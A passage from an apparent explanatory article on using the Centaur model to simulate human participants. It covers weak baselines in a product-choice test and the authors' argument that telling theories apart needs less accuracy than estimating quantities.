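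But the two simple rules are weak baselines, because both ignore the size of the differences between ratings, which clearly matters when one product scores far higher than the other. A plain weighted sum of the ratings would have been a harder test, and the two theories found with human participants were both variations on it. The task was also close to Centaur's training data and involved no feedback or learning over time, where Namazova and colleagues had found problems.

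Jagadish and colleagues argue that a simulator needs less accuracy to find theories than to estimate quantities. If 75% of people would choose a product, and one theory predicts 80% while another predicts 30%, a simulator that estimates 65% still favours the right theory. If the theories instead predicted 78% and 70%, the same ten-point error would favour the wrong one. They therefore recommend switching to human participants when the remaining theories make similar predictions, or when the experiments become less like the data the simulator was trained on.
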